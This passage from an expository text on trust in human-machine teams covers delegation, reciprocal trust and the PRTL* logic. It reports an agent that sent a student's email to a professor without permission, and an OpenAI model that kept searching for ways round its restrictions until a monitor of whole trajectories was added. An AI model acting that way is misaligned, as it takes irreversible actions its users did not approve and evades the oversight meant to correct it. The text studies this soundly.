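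Expiring permissions avoid some of these difficulties. Zhu and Wang mention credentials that last only as long as somebody keeps renewing them. If the robot's permission to open doors lapsed two minutes after the last renewal, it could open doors for at most two minutes after losing contact with Ana, whereas a fixed twenty-minute permission could let it continue for nearly twenty. With the renewable permission, however, a two-minute gap in the radio link would also halt a survey she was still relying on.

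### Delegation regret

Ana can at least try to cancel the buses, but a person whose agent has sent an email can't take it back. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent had to write and send an email to a professor. The version they used sent it without showing it to the student first.

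Afterwards the students rated each task on scales from 1 to 5. Their trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. Their preference for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. In their comments, all 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user accepts that an agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. They distinguish it from disappointment with a bad result and from confusion about what a machine has done.

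It is debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to draft and send the email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. This student had given the authority but wanted a last chance to withdraw it. On that reading, the agent's fault was that it left no time between showing the draft and sending it, so the student had neither the feedback nor the power to intervene.

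The researchers had expected high stakes to matter. In the task they classed as having the highest stakes, the agent had to find the correct final version of an assignment and check that nothing was missing. Students were still content to let it proceed without asking, probably because it only reported its answer and they could check the files themselves. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, but they acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways and that everyone did them in the same order.

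The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the loss of trust may have come from ordinary dissatisfaction with the email. The researchers also did not measure regret directly, but inferred it from students who rated the result as a success and complained about the lack of permission.

Afterwards, the students mostly wanted to narrow what they delegated. None refused to use the agent again. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and 15 asked for better previews of what it was about to do. Of the five interventions, specifying the task more tightly is closest to what they wanted. A short delay before sending might satisfy some of them with fewer interruptions, since a student who was happy with the text would not have to do anything. But it would protect only students who were watching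 the screen.

### Restoring a delegation

A trustor who has stopped relying on a machine faces yet another threshold if she wants to go back to it. Suppose Ana did recall the robot, and the searcher is now in the corridor. She then learns about the second operator, who promises to leave the robot alone, and her trust in it rises to 0.684. Switching back would again cost 1.5 points, so she needs

18p − 8 − 1.5 > 3

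which requires p to be above 12.5/18, or 0.694. She should let the searcher finish. For the next corridor she has no switching cost, and if it is much like this one, 0.684 is enough to send the robot. She therefore needs 0.528 to carry on with the robot, 0.611 to start with it, and 0.694 to return to it in the middle of a job.

She can also restore the robot's authority in stages, for example by letting it film right away but having it ask before it opens a door.

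OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale when it paused access to a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, during limited internal use, staff saw the model take unwanted actions that existing tests had not predicted. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, whereas this one often kept looking for a way round it.

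According to the account of the pause, staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests. They found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions during long runs, so they trained it to remember them better. They also gave users a clearer view of what it was doing.

The most important change was probably that OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole course of the work. Checks on single actions had missed cases in which every step looked acceptable but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

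OpenAI tested the new arrangement by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and staff judged the missed actions to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

The company restored a different delegation from the one it had paused. Users now relied on the model together with a monitor, much as Ana could rely on a weak robot with a crew member watching it. The monitor's usefulness depends partly on whether the user who gets the alert is ready to judge a session that may have been running for days. The company says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. That should make users less likely to dismiss alerts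 without considering them, as long as the tuning doesn't also remove the alerts that matter.

The evidence for the restoration is limited. It comes from OpenAI itself, which does not report how often failures occurred or were caught. Replaying old incidents is a better test of whether safeguards would stop the same failures than of how they would handle new ones, and OpenAI concedes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early signs that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, as reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring and containment further.

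## Trust in both directions

OpenAI's monitor can pause a session, but it then depends on the user to judge what the model has been doing. Ana's robot also depends on people, to clear rubble that blocks its path. If it waits for a searcher who never comes, it loses time it could have spent on another route. A machine in a human-machine team may need to assess the people it works with, as they assess it.

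### What people mean by reciprocal trust

Someone who calls trust reciprocal may be making any of four claims, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory treats each differently.

| Claim | Example | Place in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Each side trusts the other | Ana counts on a searcher's film, and he counts on her to call him out if the ceiling moves | common, but trust can also run one way |
| Being trusted changes the trustee | a recruit takes more care because Ana is relying on him | accepted, though the change can be for the worse |
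| Each side has beliefs about the other's trust | the searcher knows that Ana is relying on him, and she knows that he knows | part of strict delegation, but not of all trust |
| Trust is an exchange of favours | Ana helps another team because she expects help in return | rejected as a definition |

Korsgaard notes in *Reciprocal Trust* that the common definition of trust between people describes one person's psychological state, even though people usually trust within relationships that benefit both sides. Under that definition, mutual trust consists of two attitudes, one held by each person, which may differ. Ana might trust a searcher completely even though the searcher thinks Ana takes too many risks.

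Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that trust "cannot be reduced to reciprocity". In their theory, Ana has to believe that the searcher will do the job, but his motive could be pay, pride, friendship, a rule or the hope of a favour. She can trust a volunteer from another city she will never be able to repay, and a robot that cannot benefit from favours. People can also exchange favours with very little trust. Two commanders who suspect each other of cheating can swap a pump for a generator by handing them over at the same moment.

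Returning kindness doesn't explain trust even in some cases where it seems most likely to. In a trust game, one player can pass money to a second, who receives more than was sent and can share the gains or keep everything. Isoni and Sugden (2019) show that if players want only to repay kindness with kindness, as in a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, they can't reach the outcome in which the first player trusts and both gain. Roughly, a first player who is confident of getting a share passes the money on because she expects to profit, which isn't especially kind, so the second player has no kindness to return.

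Isoni and Sugden avoid this paradox by supposing that people want to play their part in practices that benefit everyone, as long as others do the same. This motive better explains why someone might honour trust, but it is only one of several.

### How trust can make itself true

Ana has been assuming that her decision to rely on a trustee doesn't affect how trustworthy the trustee is. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that it can. Relying on someone can make them more trustworthy, so that trust is self-fulfilling, or less trustworthy, so that it is self-defeating.

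The new recruit had a 0.55 chance of completing a survey, below Ana's threshold of 0.611. But perhaps that is his chance on an ordinary day, and he would prepare more carefully if he knew that the evacuees were waiting for his film. If this raised his chance to 0.65, sending him would be worth 3.7 points, more than the 3 she gets from the experienced searcher. Ana therefore needs to estimate his chance of success if she relies on him. Earlier, she had a reason to send him because she valued showing trust in him for the good of the team, but this didn't lead her to expect a better film. Evidence that he responds well to trust would let her expect a better film, which is also a reason to send him.

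Distrust can confirm itself in the same way. If close checking discourages the recruit and his chance falls to 0.45, Ana will think she was right to doubt him, and none of the surveys in her records will show what he does when she trusts him.

Economists have found both patterns in experiments with people. Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, in *The self-fulfilling property of trust*, call a person trust responsive if she fulfils trust because she believes that the other person trusts her. They asked trustors how confident they were that the trustee would fulfil their trust, then gave the trustees evidence of this confidence and asked them to estimate it. They found strong trust responsiveness, and had designed the experiment to distinguish it from other motives, such as repaying kindness, helping someone in need or disliking inequality. Sapienza and Zingales (2009), in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?*,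 report that people behave in an untrustworthy way when they see that others expect little of them. They suggest that this is because people feel less guilty about disappointing low expectations.

Trusting a person can also make them less likely to do what they are trusted to do. An experienced searcher who hears that Ana never checks his films may stop checking them himself, and a dishonest contractor may have been waiting for someone to leave him alone with the keys.

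Trust in a machine can change the result without affecting the machine itself. If Ana trusts the robot, she keeps her crew out of the corridor, so its path is clear. If she doubts it, she sends two people to walk beside it, and it keeps stopping to avoid them. If their presence lowers the opportunity factor from 0.8 to 0.6, her degree of trust drops from 0.616 to 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.855 ≈ 0.46. Both her confidence and her doubt therefore help bring about the result she expects.

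Trust can be self-defeating, as it would be with a phone app that tells evacuees which staircase is emptiest. The advice would be good for the first ten people who followed it, but if all 300 people in the building trusted it, they would crowd onto the same stairs.

### Does the trustee have to know?

The robot and the app do not need to know that anyone trusts them, because the trustors change the circumstances by their own behaviour. Trust responsiveness, by definition, requires the trustee to believe that somebody trusts it. This belief may be false, so Ana could get the extra care from her recruit by pretending to trust him more than she does, at least until he found out.

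The dishonest contractor only needs to know that he has the keys and nobody is watching. He would behave the same way if Ana had left him alone by mistake.

Falcone and Miceli, in *The complex relationship between trusting and being trustworthy*, distinguish three mental paths by which a trustor's attitude can make a trustee more trustworthy. They also treat trust as a sign that the trustor is trustworthy herself. Trust might be such a sign partly because people who cheat tend to expect others to cheat. A searcher could therefore learn something about Ana from her reliance on a stranger, but only if he can observe and interpret it.

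An agent built on a language model is a less clear case. If Ana writes that she is relying on it completely, that sentence becomes part of its input and could change its output, as any other sentence could. She could test this by running the same fifty jobs with and without the sentence. A difference would show that the sentence affects the output, but not that the agent feels guilty about letting her down.

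### How a machine forms trust in a person

Artificial trust is a machine's estimate of whether a human teammate can and will do a task. *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) divides making this estimate into steps. In Ana's building, the robot might use these steps to decide whether to ask a searcher or the engineer to clear some rubble.

1. The robot records behaviour it can observe, such as how quickly each person has cleared rubble before, how often they came when called, and how often they left before finishing.
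2. From this it infers qualities it can't observe. These are the ability, benevolence and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust at work, together with the person's strategy, meaning what they think a job will cost them and bring them.
3. It combines these into a belief about competence (whether the person can clear this rubble) and a belief about willingness (whether they will).
4. It uses the two beliefs to decide whom to ask, whether to offer help, or whether to look for another route.

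The observable signs are called manifesta and the hidden qualities krypta, terms from earlier work by Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta. The last two beliefs come from Falcone and Castelfranchi.

In an invented example, the robot rates the searcher's competence at 0.9 and his willingness at 0.5, and the engineer's competence at 0.7 and willingness at 0.9. If it multiplies the two ratings, as in Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, the searcher scores 0.45 and the engineer 0.63, so it should ask the engineer. Finding out why the searcher is unwilling would be even better. If he ignores calls only when the rubble is on another floor, the robot can keep asking him about rubble nearby.

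The inference in the second step is the weakest part. Someone who leaves a job early may lack the strength for it, dislike the robot, often break promises, or have a more urgent job elsewhere. The machine has to work out the cause, as Ana did with her robot's failures, but it usually has no log to check. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023) also point out that most of these qualities come from studies of people working with people, so nobody yet knows how much they matter when one party is a machine.

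### A supermarket with two demanding agents

In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) tested which signs are useful by having 54 people play a simple computer game for ten minutes. Each participant collected products in a supermarket for two software agents, X and Z, which made requests at the same time. The participant chose which agent to help, looked for the product, brought it back and pressed a button marked "Collected". They could also press the button without bringing the product, which the program counted as a lie, or give up.

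A delivery earned 10 points for the participant and 10 for the team. A lie also earned the participant 10 but took 5 from the team, while giving up took 5 from each. The fastest way to raise a personal score was therefore to lie every time.

The researchers wanted varied behaviour, so they assigned participants at random to four groups. One group played the basic game. Another could see all the products from any distance. A third imagined that X was a friend and Z a newcomer. The last group imagined having a temporary job that paid according to their personal score.

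The program measured ability by the time and steps that a delivery took, allowing for distance. It measured benevolence by how far the participant favoured one agent, and integrity by counting lies and abandoned jobs and comparing how many affected each agent. Afterwards the participants rated their own ability, benevolence and integrity. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had no independent measure of how trustworthy anyone was, so they compared the program's observations with these ratings and with the number and proportion of successful deliveries.

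The results suggest that signs of all three qualities influence trustworthiness, but that the participants' playing strategy and how they weighed possible gains and losses influence it more. This makes it harder for a machine to judge character from behaviour. A participant who lied constantly might be dishonest, or might have noticed that the rules of a harmless game rewarded lying.

Two of the measures also call for some caution. A participant who brought the wrong product by mistake and pressed "Collected" would count as a liar, although the researchers thought the task too easy for this to happen much. The program also counted X's request as refused whenever a participant helped Z, which could make someone who treated both agents fairly appear unreliable to each. Someone who divided their help equally and delivered every product would succeed with only about half of X's requests, while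 someone who always ignored Z could succeed with all of them.

The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and used agents that followed fixed scripts. The study is best read as a test of possible measures, as the researchers intended, and it doesn't show that a machine can work out whom to trust.

### Appropriate mutual trust

*Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) defines appropriate mutual trust between a person and a machine as a state in which each one's trust in the other matches the other's actual trustworthiness. A robot that trusts a human searcher too much waits for help that doesn't come, and one that trusts him too little struggles with rubble he would have moved.

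The two levels of trust don't have to be equal. Ana could be right to trust the robot at 0.6 while the robot is right to trust her at 0.95. Each side also has to judge how trustworthy the other is toward it, not just in general, because trustworthiness may depend on who is relying on whom. For example, the searcher may answer every call from Ana but only half of those from the robot.

In an example from Centeio Jorge and colleagues, a person normally drives a car by following its instructions, but the car takes over when it recognises danger. To know when to take over, the car has to estimate how well the driver drives and whether she trusts its instructions, since a skilled driver who thinks the car is stupid may ignore a warning to brake. The car therefore needs a belief about her belief about the car, and a formal logic can express such nested beliefs exactly.

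If the car infers that its driver underestimates it, it could start explaining its instructions. The researchers note that a machine might change either its own trustworthiness or only how people perceive it. Changing only perception would allow manipulation, but a car that persuaded its driver to trust it more than its braking justified would no longer meet their definition.

The main difficulty is that nobody can look up how trustworthy a person or machine is and compare that with how much they are trusted. The robot succeeded in 18 of 20 surveys, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 percent for its true success rate, so trust of 0.75 or 0.95 could be appropriate. There is usually even less evidence about a person the machine has just met. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the beliefs arise or how to evaluate them.

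People's behaviour can also change when the machine acts on its estimates of them. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, observe that when a machine allocates tasks according to its trust in people, its choices and the way it communicates them can change how much those people trust it, and so how they work with it. If the robot always calls the engineer, the searcher may decide that it has little trust in him and stop responding altogether.

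### Relationship equity

People who work together for months seem to rely on more than their latest estimate of each other. If a searcher has often stayed late to help, Ana will probably forgive him a missed call that she would hold against a stranger. Ewart de Visser and colleagues proposed in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (2020) that human-robot teams build up something similar, which they call relationship equity. They describe it as an emotional resource that predicts the amount of goodwill between two parties.

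Trust works roughly like a bank balance. Considerate acts, such as warning a partner early or apologising for a mistake, add to it, and failures or slights subtract from it. To use invented numbers, if a small kindness adds 1 point and an abandoned job subtracts 4, six kindnesses and one abandoned job leave a balance of 2, so the relationship survives. If the job were abandoned on the first day, before any kindnesses, the balance would be −4.

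Programmers can already compute a rough version of this for one side. According to Centeio Jorge and colleagues' 2021 paper, Joana Urbano and colleagues estimate a trustee's benevolence towards a particular trustor from their past agreements:

benevolence = ½ × trend in past dealings + ½ × average value of past agreements

If the trend is 0.6 and ten agreements have had a total value of 8, benevolence is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The formula needs at least two earlier dealings, and each new one changes the result. It measures how well the trustee has treated the trustor, whereas de Visser and colleagues mean an emotional resource. It is doubtful whether a robot can have one, but the person's side of the balance makes sense even if the robot's side is only a stored number.

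De Visser and colleagues built their model from existing research and did not test it in an experiment. In Kroon's rescue game, trust kept falling after the robot promised to do better, but the game wasn't designed to test relationship equity and was too short for much goodwill to build up.

A proper test of relationship equity would take weeks. Two groups could work with robots that had identical records of success, but only one group's robot would give early warnings and acknowledge its mistakes. Both robots would then fail in the same way. If relationship equity exists, the group that received the warnings and acknowledgments should forgive its robot sooner.

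Even then, forgiving it might be a mistake. A single balance, like a tally of successes, mixes up causes, and a pleasant manner doesn't strengthen weak tracks. Goodwill is most useful when it keeps a team working together long enough for somebody to find out what went wrong. If goodwill leads Ana to send a charming robot into a corridor it can't cross, her trust is no longer appropriate.

### Who can end the arrangement

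The two sides are also unequal in power. Ana can stop the robot, replace it, change its task or take away its authority. The robot can refuse a route that its software rules out, warn her that it may fail, or ask for help. If it gives its human supervisor a trust rating of 0.2, it still can't dismiss her. Ana was in a similar position when her commander ordered her to use a robot she expected to fail.

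Military and training specialists seem to want trust to run in both directions. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports a survey of subject-matter experts on what autonomous teammates in a simulated training environment must be able to do. The experts gave an average rating of 4.50 to accepting guidance from teammates as conditions and priorities change, and 4.25 to watching for conditions in which failure is likely and telling teammates not to rely on the automation there. A companion survey of researchers, published under the same title in the same year, included a requirement that autonomous teammates follow a chain of command. Only eight researchers answered its items on guidance and progress reports, so it is a small sample of opinion.

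The asymmetry is reasonable because people answer for the outcome and some choices depend on values more than on skill. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes varying a robot's degree of autonomy, partly so that people can take responsibility when a situation calls for a value judgement. The robot may be better than Ana at estimating whether a ceiling will hold, but she should decide whether to risk sending a searcher under it.

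A machine that can't revoke anything still has some power. The car in the earlier example takes over the steering from its driver. A robot that stops asking one searcher for help has in practice withdrawn its reliance on him, even if nobody authorised it to judge him and he never hears about it. Ana can switch the robot off, but the searcher may have no control over it.

### Should machines rate their teammates?

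The best argument for having machines rate people is that a machine may detect something colleagues miss. Sending the weak robot with a tired crew member watching its camera feed was worth only 0.8 points to Ana, but she may not see that he is tired. If the robot reports that he has missed seven of its last ten alerts, she can send the searcher instead and get 3 points, so the report is worth 2.2 points. It could also spare the crew member blame for an accident he was too tired to prevent.

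People may mind such ratings less than one would expect if the machine explains them. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, had 120 people work with a software robot to search for victims in a simulated disaster. The robot scored its trust in the participant separately for searching, clearing obstacles and rescuing victims. Each score was the sum of a competence belief and a willingness belief, started at 0 and could range from −1 to 1.

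The robot raised or lowered these beliefs in steps of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 and added them to get a score. A false report of a critically injured victim, for example, took 0.4 off both beliefs, which would bring a score of 0.5 down to −0.3. Adding the beliefs lets a very competent person make up for being somewhat unwilling, which Castelfranchi and Falcone's multiplication would allow much less. But multiplication wouldn't work here, since two beliefs of −0.5 would produce a positive score.

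A control group heard nothing about the scores. The others learned about them in one of five ways, four of which included explanations, such as a message that trust had fallen because a victim wasn't where the participant had said. On a scale from 1 to 5, the control group's trust in the robot averaged 3.66, while the averages for the four groups that got explanations ranged from 4.09 to 4.24. These groups were also more satisfied. The fifth group saw a coloured bar chart without explanations, which made no significant difference to trust or satisfaction.

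The robot also gave higher competence scores to three of the five informed groups, averaging 0.80 to 0.82 compared with 0.66 for the control group. These participants may have become better teammates, or they may have learned what the robot rewarded. For instance, it raised its trust when a person announced they were about to search a room. Announcing a search helps the team if the person then searches thoroughly, but someone could also announce every search and hurry through the rooms.

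These results provide little evidence about how people react to bad ratings. The robot's trust stayed high in all the groups, so few participants had a machine explain that it didn't trust them. Most participants were also young and had a background in computer science, and they played a single ten-minute mission in which a poor score had no consequences for their jobs.

Outside a game, a low rating can also become permanent. Suppose the robot starts each searcher with two imagined successes and one imagined failure, a rating of 0.67, and asks for help only from people rated above 0.6. A good searcher misses his first call because his radio is off. His rating drops to 2/4, or 0.5, so the robot never calls him again and he can't raise it. He also gets less practice than his colleagues, which may eventually make the rating accurate. The robot could avoid this by occasionally asking low-rated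 people for help when little depends on the answer, and by letting the searcher report that his radio was off.

Some ratings are also easier to justify than others. A crew member can check and dispute a record such as "He missed seven of the last ten alerts", and it matters for the next twenty minutes. A rating such as "His integrity is 0.4" judges his character from the same observations, though the supermarket game suggests that it may actually reflect how he weighed effort against reward that day. A fire service that wants its robots to know who is likely to answer a call could let them keep a record of missed alerts during the mission, show it to the person concerned, and delete it before anyone uses it to decide on promotions.

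## A formal model that computes trust and intention

A robot that keeps a record of missed alerts needs one rule to turn the record into a degree of trust, and another to choose whom to call based on that trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe both steps in words and offer a simple formula for the first. Logicians later put their theory into formal logic, but did not include numbers or consider automatic checking. Huang and colleagues then wanted rules exact enough for a computer to check.

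Their logic is called PRTL*, short for probabilistic rational temporal logic. "Temporal" refers to words such as "next", "eventually" and "always". A designer can use PRTL* to ask whether the probability that Ana will eventually trust the robot to film the corridor is at least 0.9. A program called a model checker would work out the answer from a model of the situation. The agents can be people or machines. An overview of the logic, *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions*, also raises the question of how much robots should trust us.

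### A game with hidden attitudes

The model is a game in which players act and chance can affect what happens next, for instance when a robot's motor fails. Each player has goals, which are usually lasting attitudes such as a taste for risk. A player also has one intention at a time, which determines how likely they are to take each action. Players cannot see one another's goals or intentions. They start with an estimate of them, or treat all possibilities as equally likely if they know nothing, and revise it by Bayes' rule as they watch the others act.

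Huang and colleagues use a trust game from a talk by the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers as their running example. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the combined 15 dollars into 40, and then either shares the money equally or keeps it all. If Bob cares only about money, he will keep it all. Alice can foresee this, so she withholds her money, although both would be better off with 20 dollars each.

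The result changes if Bob also values Alice's trust. Suppose gaining it is worth 5 dollars to him and losing it costs him 20. Sharing is then worth 25 dollars to Bob, while keeping is worth only 20, so Alice can safely invest.

Huang and colleagues represent this motive with goals and beliefs instead of extra dollars. Alice is either active and invests with probability 0.9, or passive and invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an investor, who wants long-term profits, or an opportunist, who wants quick ones. An opportunist always keeps the money, while an investor shares it if he is confident enough that Alice is active.

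The players know different things, so they can assign different probabilities to the same outcome. Suppose Alice is active, thinks Bob has a 0.5 chance of being an investor, and thinks an investor would share with probability 0.75. She puts the chance that both end up with 20 dollars at 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.34. Bob knows that he is an investor and would share. If he thinks Alice is active with probability 2/3, he puts the chance at 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

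### The best Bob could do and the worst he may do

Competence trust is A's estimate of how likely B would be to complete a task if B took on the best intention permitted to it. Disposition trust is A's estimate of how likely B would be to complete it under the worst intention that B may actually take on. Since A doesn't know exactly what has happened so far or what B is like, both estimates are averages over the possibilities, weighted by A's beliefs:

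competence trust = sum of (A's belief in each possibility × B's best chance in it)

disposition trust = sum of (A's belief in each possibility × B's worst chance in it)

These definitions apply to questions with a lower limit, such as whether trust is at least 0.9. For questions with an upper limit, the definitions of best and worst are swapped.

Suppose Alice has invested and wonders whether Bob will share. She gives even odds on his type, and an investor will in fact share.

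| Bob's type | Alice's belief | Chance of sharing under his best permitted intention | Chance of sharing under the worst intention he may take on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Opportunist | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 0.5 |

Alice's competence trust is 1 because either type could share if he chose to, and her disposition trust is 1/2 because only the investor will.

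Disposition trust already includes ability, since it is the probability that the task gets done. Suppose Ana is 80 percent sure that a robot has taken on a survey, and the robot completes 90 percent of the surveys it takes on. Her competence trust is 0.9 and her disposition trust is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula multiplies separate factors, but multiplying these two figures would count the robot's ability twice.

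The model also computes a third number, Alice's belief that Bob will share. She thinks an investor shares only three times out of four, so this belief is 0.5 × 0.75 = 3/8, lower than her disposition trust of 1/2. The difference matters if she uses these numbers to decide whether to invest. Investing is worth 20 dollars times the chance that Bob shares, and withholding is worth 10 dollars. If she took that chance to be 1/2, she would be indifferent, but at 3/8 investing is worth only 7.50 dollars, so she should withhold.

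Her belief is the better guide because it depends only on what she knows. Disposition trust depends on which intentions Bob may actually take on, which Alice can't see. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest an alternative definition that uses Alice's own expectations about Bob's intentions, which would give 3/8 here. They keep the simpler version because, under the alternative, an agent reasoning about another's trust would need beliefs about other agents' expectations.

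They also define dependence. In their main definition, A strongly depends on B for a result if A does not currently expect the result with the required probability, but would if B took on a suitable intention (or the reverse). This definition is too broad for Ana's case. Before she has sent anyone, she expects no film, and the robot could provide one, so she counts as strongly dependent on the robot even if a searcher is available. A second definition avoids this by requiring that B could prevent the result whatever A did. Ana then depends on the robot only when she has no other way to get the film.

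Agent A weakly depends on agent B if A expects that what B will probably do is more likely to achieve the result than anything A could do alone. This definition compares only the chances of success. If the searcher is more likely than the robot to bring back a good film, Ana does not even weakly depend on the robot, although the cracked ceiling gives her a strong reason to prefer the robot. Huang and colleagues note that the definition could compare expected rewards instead.

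### Guards

A guard is a condition on an agent's beliefs that switches an intention on or off. For an investor, Bob's guards are:

- share if he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active
- keep otherwise

An opportunist's guards always select "keep".

Bob starts out thinking that Alice is active with probability 2/3. When she invests, he learns something about her, because an active Alice invests three times as often as a passive one. His belief that she is active rises to

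(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7

or about 0.86, so he shares.

One of the paper's later examples reverses the starting figures, apparently by mistake, so that Alice is more likely to be passive. Starting from 1/3, the same calculation raises Bob's belief to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. This is below 0.7, so he keeps all 40 dollars.

This change would also lower Alice's disposition trust from 1/2 to 0, since neither type of Bob would share now. Disposition trust is supposed to be Alice's subjective evaluation, but here it changes because of something in Bob's mind, while her evidence and beliefs stay the same.

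Guards can also return a probability instead of a yes or no. If an investor's guard for sharing returned his belief that Alice is active, and his guard for keeping returned his belief that she is passive, he would share with probability 6/7 and keep with probability 1/7. Disposition trust would fall to 0 even though he usually shares, because it depends only on the worst intention he may adopt. Huang and colleagues advise designers to give agents few possible intentions at any point, preferably one. That is practical for software but harder to justify when modelling a person who often does something and occasionally doesn't.

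Guards suit Ana's intention to rely on her robot. They have to refer to how things are now and cannot contain words such as "eventually", so she can't use the condition that the robot will film the corridor. She can instead call the survey ready if the corridor is passable and the robot is able to film it, has taken on the job and is set to persist. Her belief that all this is true is 0.616. Her guards are:

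- send the robot if she believes with probability above 0.611 that the survey is ready
- send the searcher otherwise

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the robot runs a start-up test, which it passes 95 percent of the time when the survey is ready and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. If the robot passes, Ana's belief rises to 0.585/(0.585 + 0.307), or about 0.66, and she sends the robot. If it fails, her belief drops to about 0.29 and she sends the searcher. A failure therefore changes her belief more than a pass does.

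With a single guard, Ana would also abandon a plan too easily, because the costs of stopping lower her threshold for carrying on to 0.528. She could write this into the guard:

- send the robot if she isn't yet committed to it and her belief is above 0.611, or if she is committed and her belief is above 0.528

Huang and colleagues follow Bratman in treating an intention as a commitment, but a guard only tests an agent's current beliefs. Any stability in the intention has to come from the condition the designer writes.

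Ana can also combine conditions on separate beliefs. The newer of two invented language-model agents scored higher under the product formula, although it overstepped its limits more often. If Ana's guard required a belief of at least 0.65 that an agent can finish and at least 0.9 that it is the kind that respects its limits, only the older agent would pass, with 0.70 and 0.95.

Guards have to cover every case. If two guards return yes, the agent takes on each intention half the time. If none do, the formula divides by zero and the agent's intention is undefined. So if Ana wrote that she would send the robot above 0.611 and the searcher below 0.5, her intention at 0.55 would be undefined.

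### A belief about someone else's trust

Bob's guard depends on whether Alice is active, which isn't quite the same as whether she trusts him. An active Alice invests 90 percent of the time whatever she thinks of Bob. The logic can express a belief about her trust directly by putting one operator inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

B(Bob, ≥ 0.7) DT(Alice, Bob, ≥ 0.5) eventually share

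B stands for belief and DT for disposition trust. The line means that Bob believes, with probability at least 0.7, that Alice's disposition trust that he will share is at least 0.5.

To check it after Alice has invested, one goes through the cases Bob considers possible. He doesn't know whether Alice is active or passive, but either kind of Alice gives even odds on his type and has a disposition trust of 1/2. The inner condition is therefore true in every case, and Bob believes it with probability 1. If it required trust of at least 0.6, it would be false in every case.

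Such a formula comes close to describing trust responsiveness, but a guard built on it would be circular. Suppose an investor shares only if he believes that Alice's disposition trust is at least 0.5. Her trust is 0.5 if he is going to share, which gives him his reason to share, and 0 if he is going to keep the money, which gives him none. Both outcomes are consistent, so the rule alone doesn't determine what he will do. To resolve this self-fulfilling pattern, a designer would again have to specify where the reasoning starts.

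### What a computer can work out

A reader can do the calculations for a game this short by hand. For PRTL* in general, Huang and colleagues proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can correctly answer every question about every model, however long it runs, even for questions about one agent's beliefs. Working out intentions from guards is also undecidable.

The difficulty comes from beliefs that keep changing. Suppose Alice and Bob play repeatedly and her type stays the same. Each time she invests, the odds that she is active triple, so Bob's belief goes from 2/3 to 6/7, then to 18/19, then to 54/55, and never returns to an earlier value. A program can't check infinitely many beliefs one at a time, but a shortcut could still make the problem decidable. Huang and colleagues ruled out a general shortcut by proving that a program for PRTL* could also solve a problem about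 randomly behaving machines that was already known to be undecidable.

They then looked for restricted versions of the logic that a computer can handle.

| Version | What a program can check | What the designer gives up | Computing effort in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | guards and nested beliefs over a limited number of steps | "always" and "until" | exponential time is enough |
| PRTL*₁ | long-run questions using "always" and "until" | guards, nested beliefs and the beliefs of more than one agent | PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows moderately, but no fast method is known |
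| PQRTL*₁ | whether an agent will become certain of something that is true | almost every other kind of question | polynomial time, which grows moderately with the size of the model |

An exponential-time computation can quickly become impractical. If every added state doubled the work, going from 10 states to 40 would multiply it by about a billion. But the bounded version, BPRTL*, keeps the features that make the theory social, and Huang and colleagues considered it the most practical starting point for software. Ana could use it to ask about the robot's next ten moves, but not to ask whether the robot will ever enter a forbidden room.

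A team can still use the fastest version to answer one useful question. Ana could check whether, whenever the robot has finished filming, there is at least a 0.95 probability that she will eventually be certain that it has. She would then know whether the robot's reporting is good enough to plan around. This version can handle the question because filming, once finished, stays finished. She could not use it to check whether she will learn that a door is open, since someone may close the door again.

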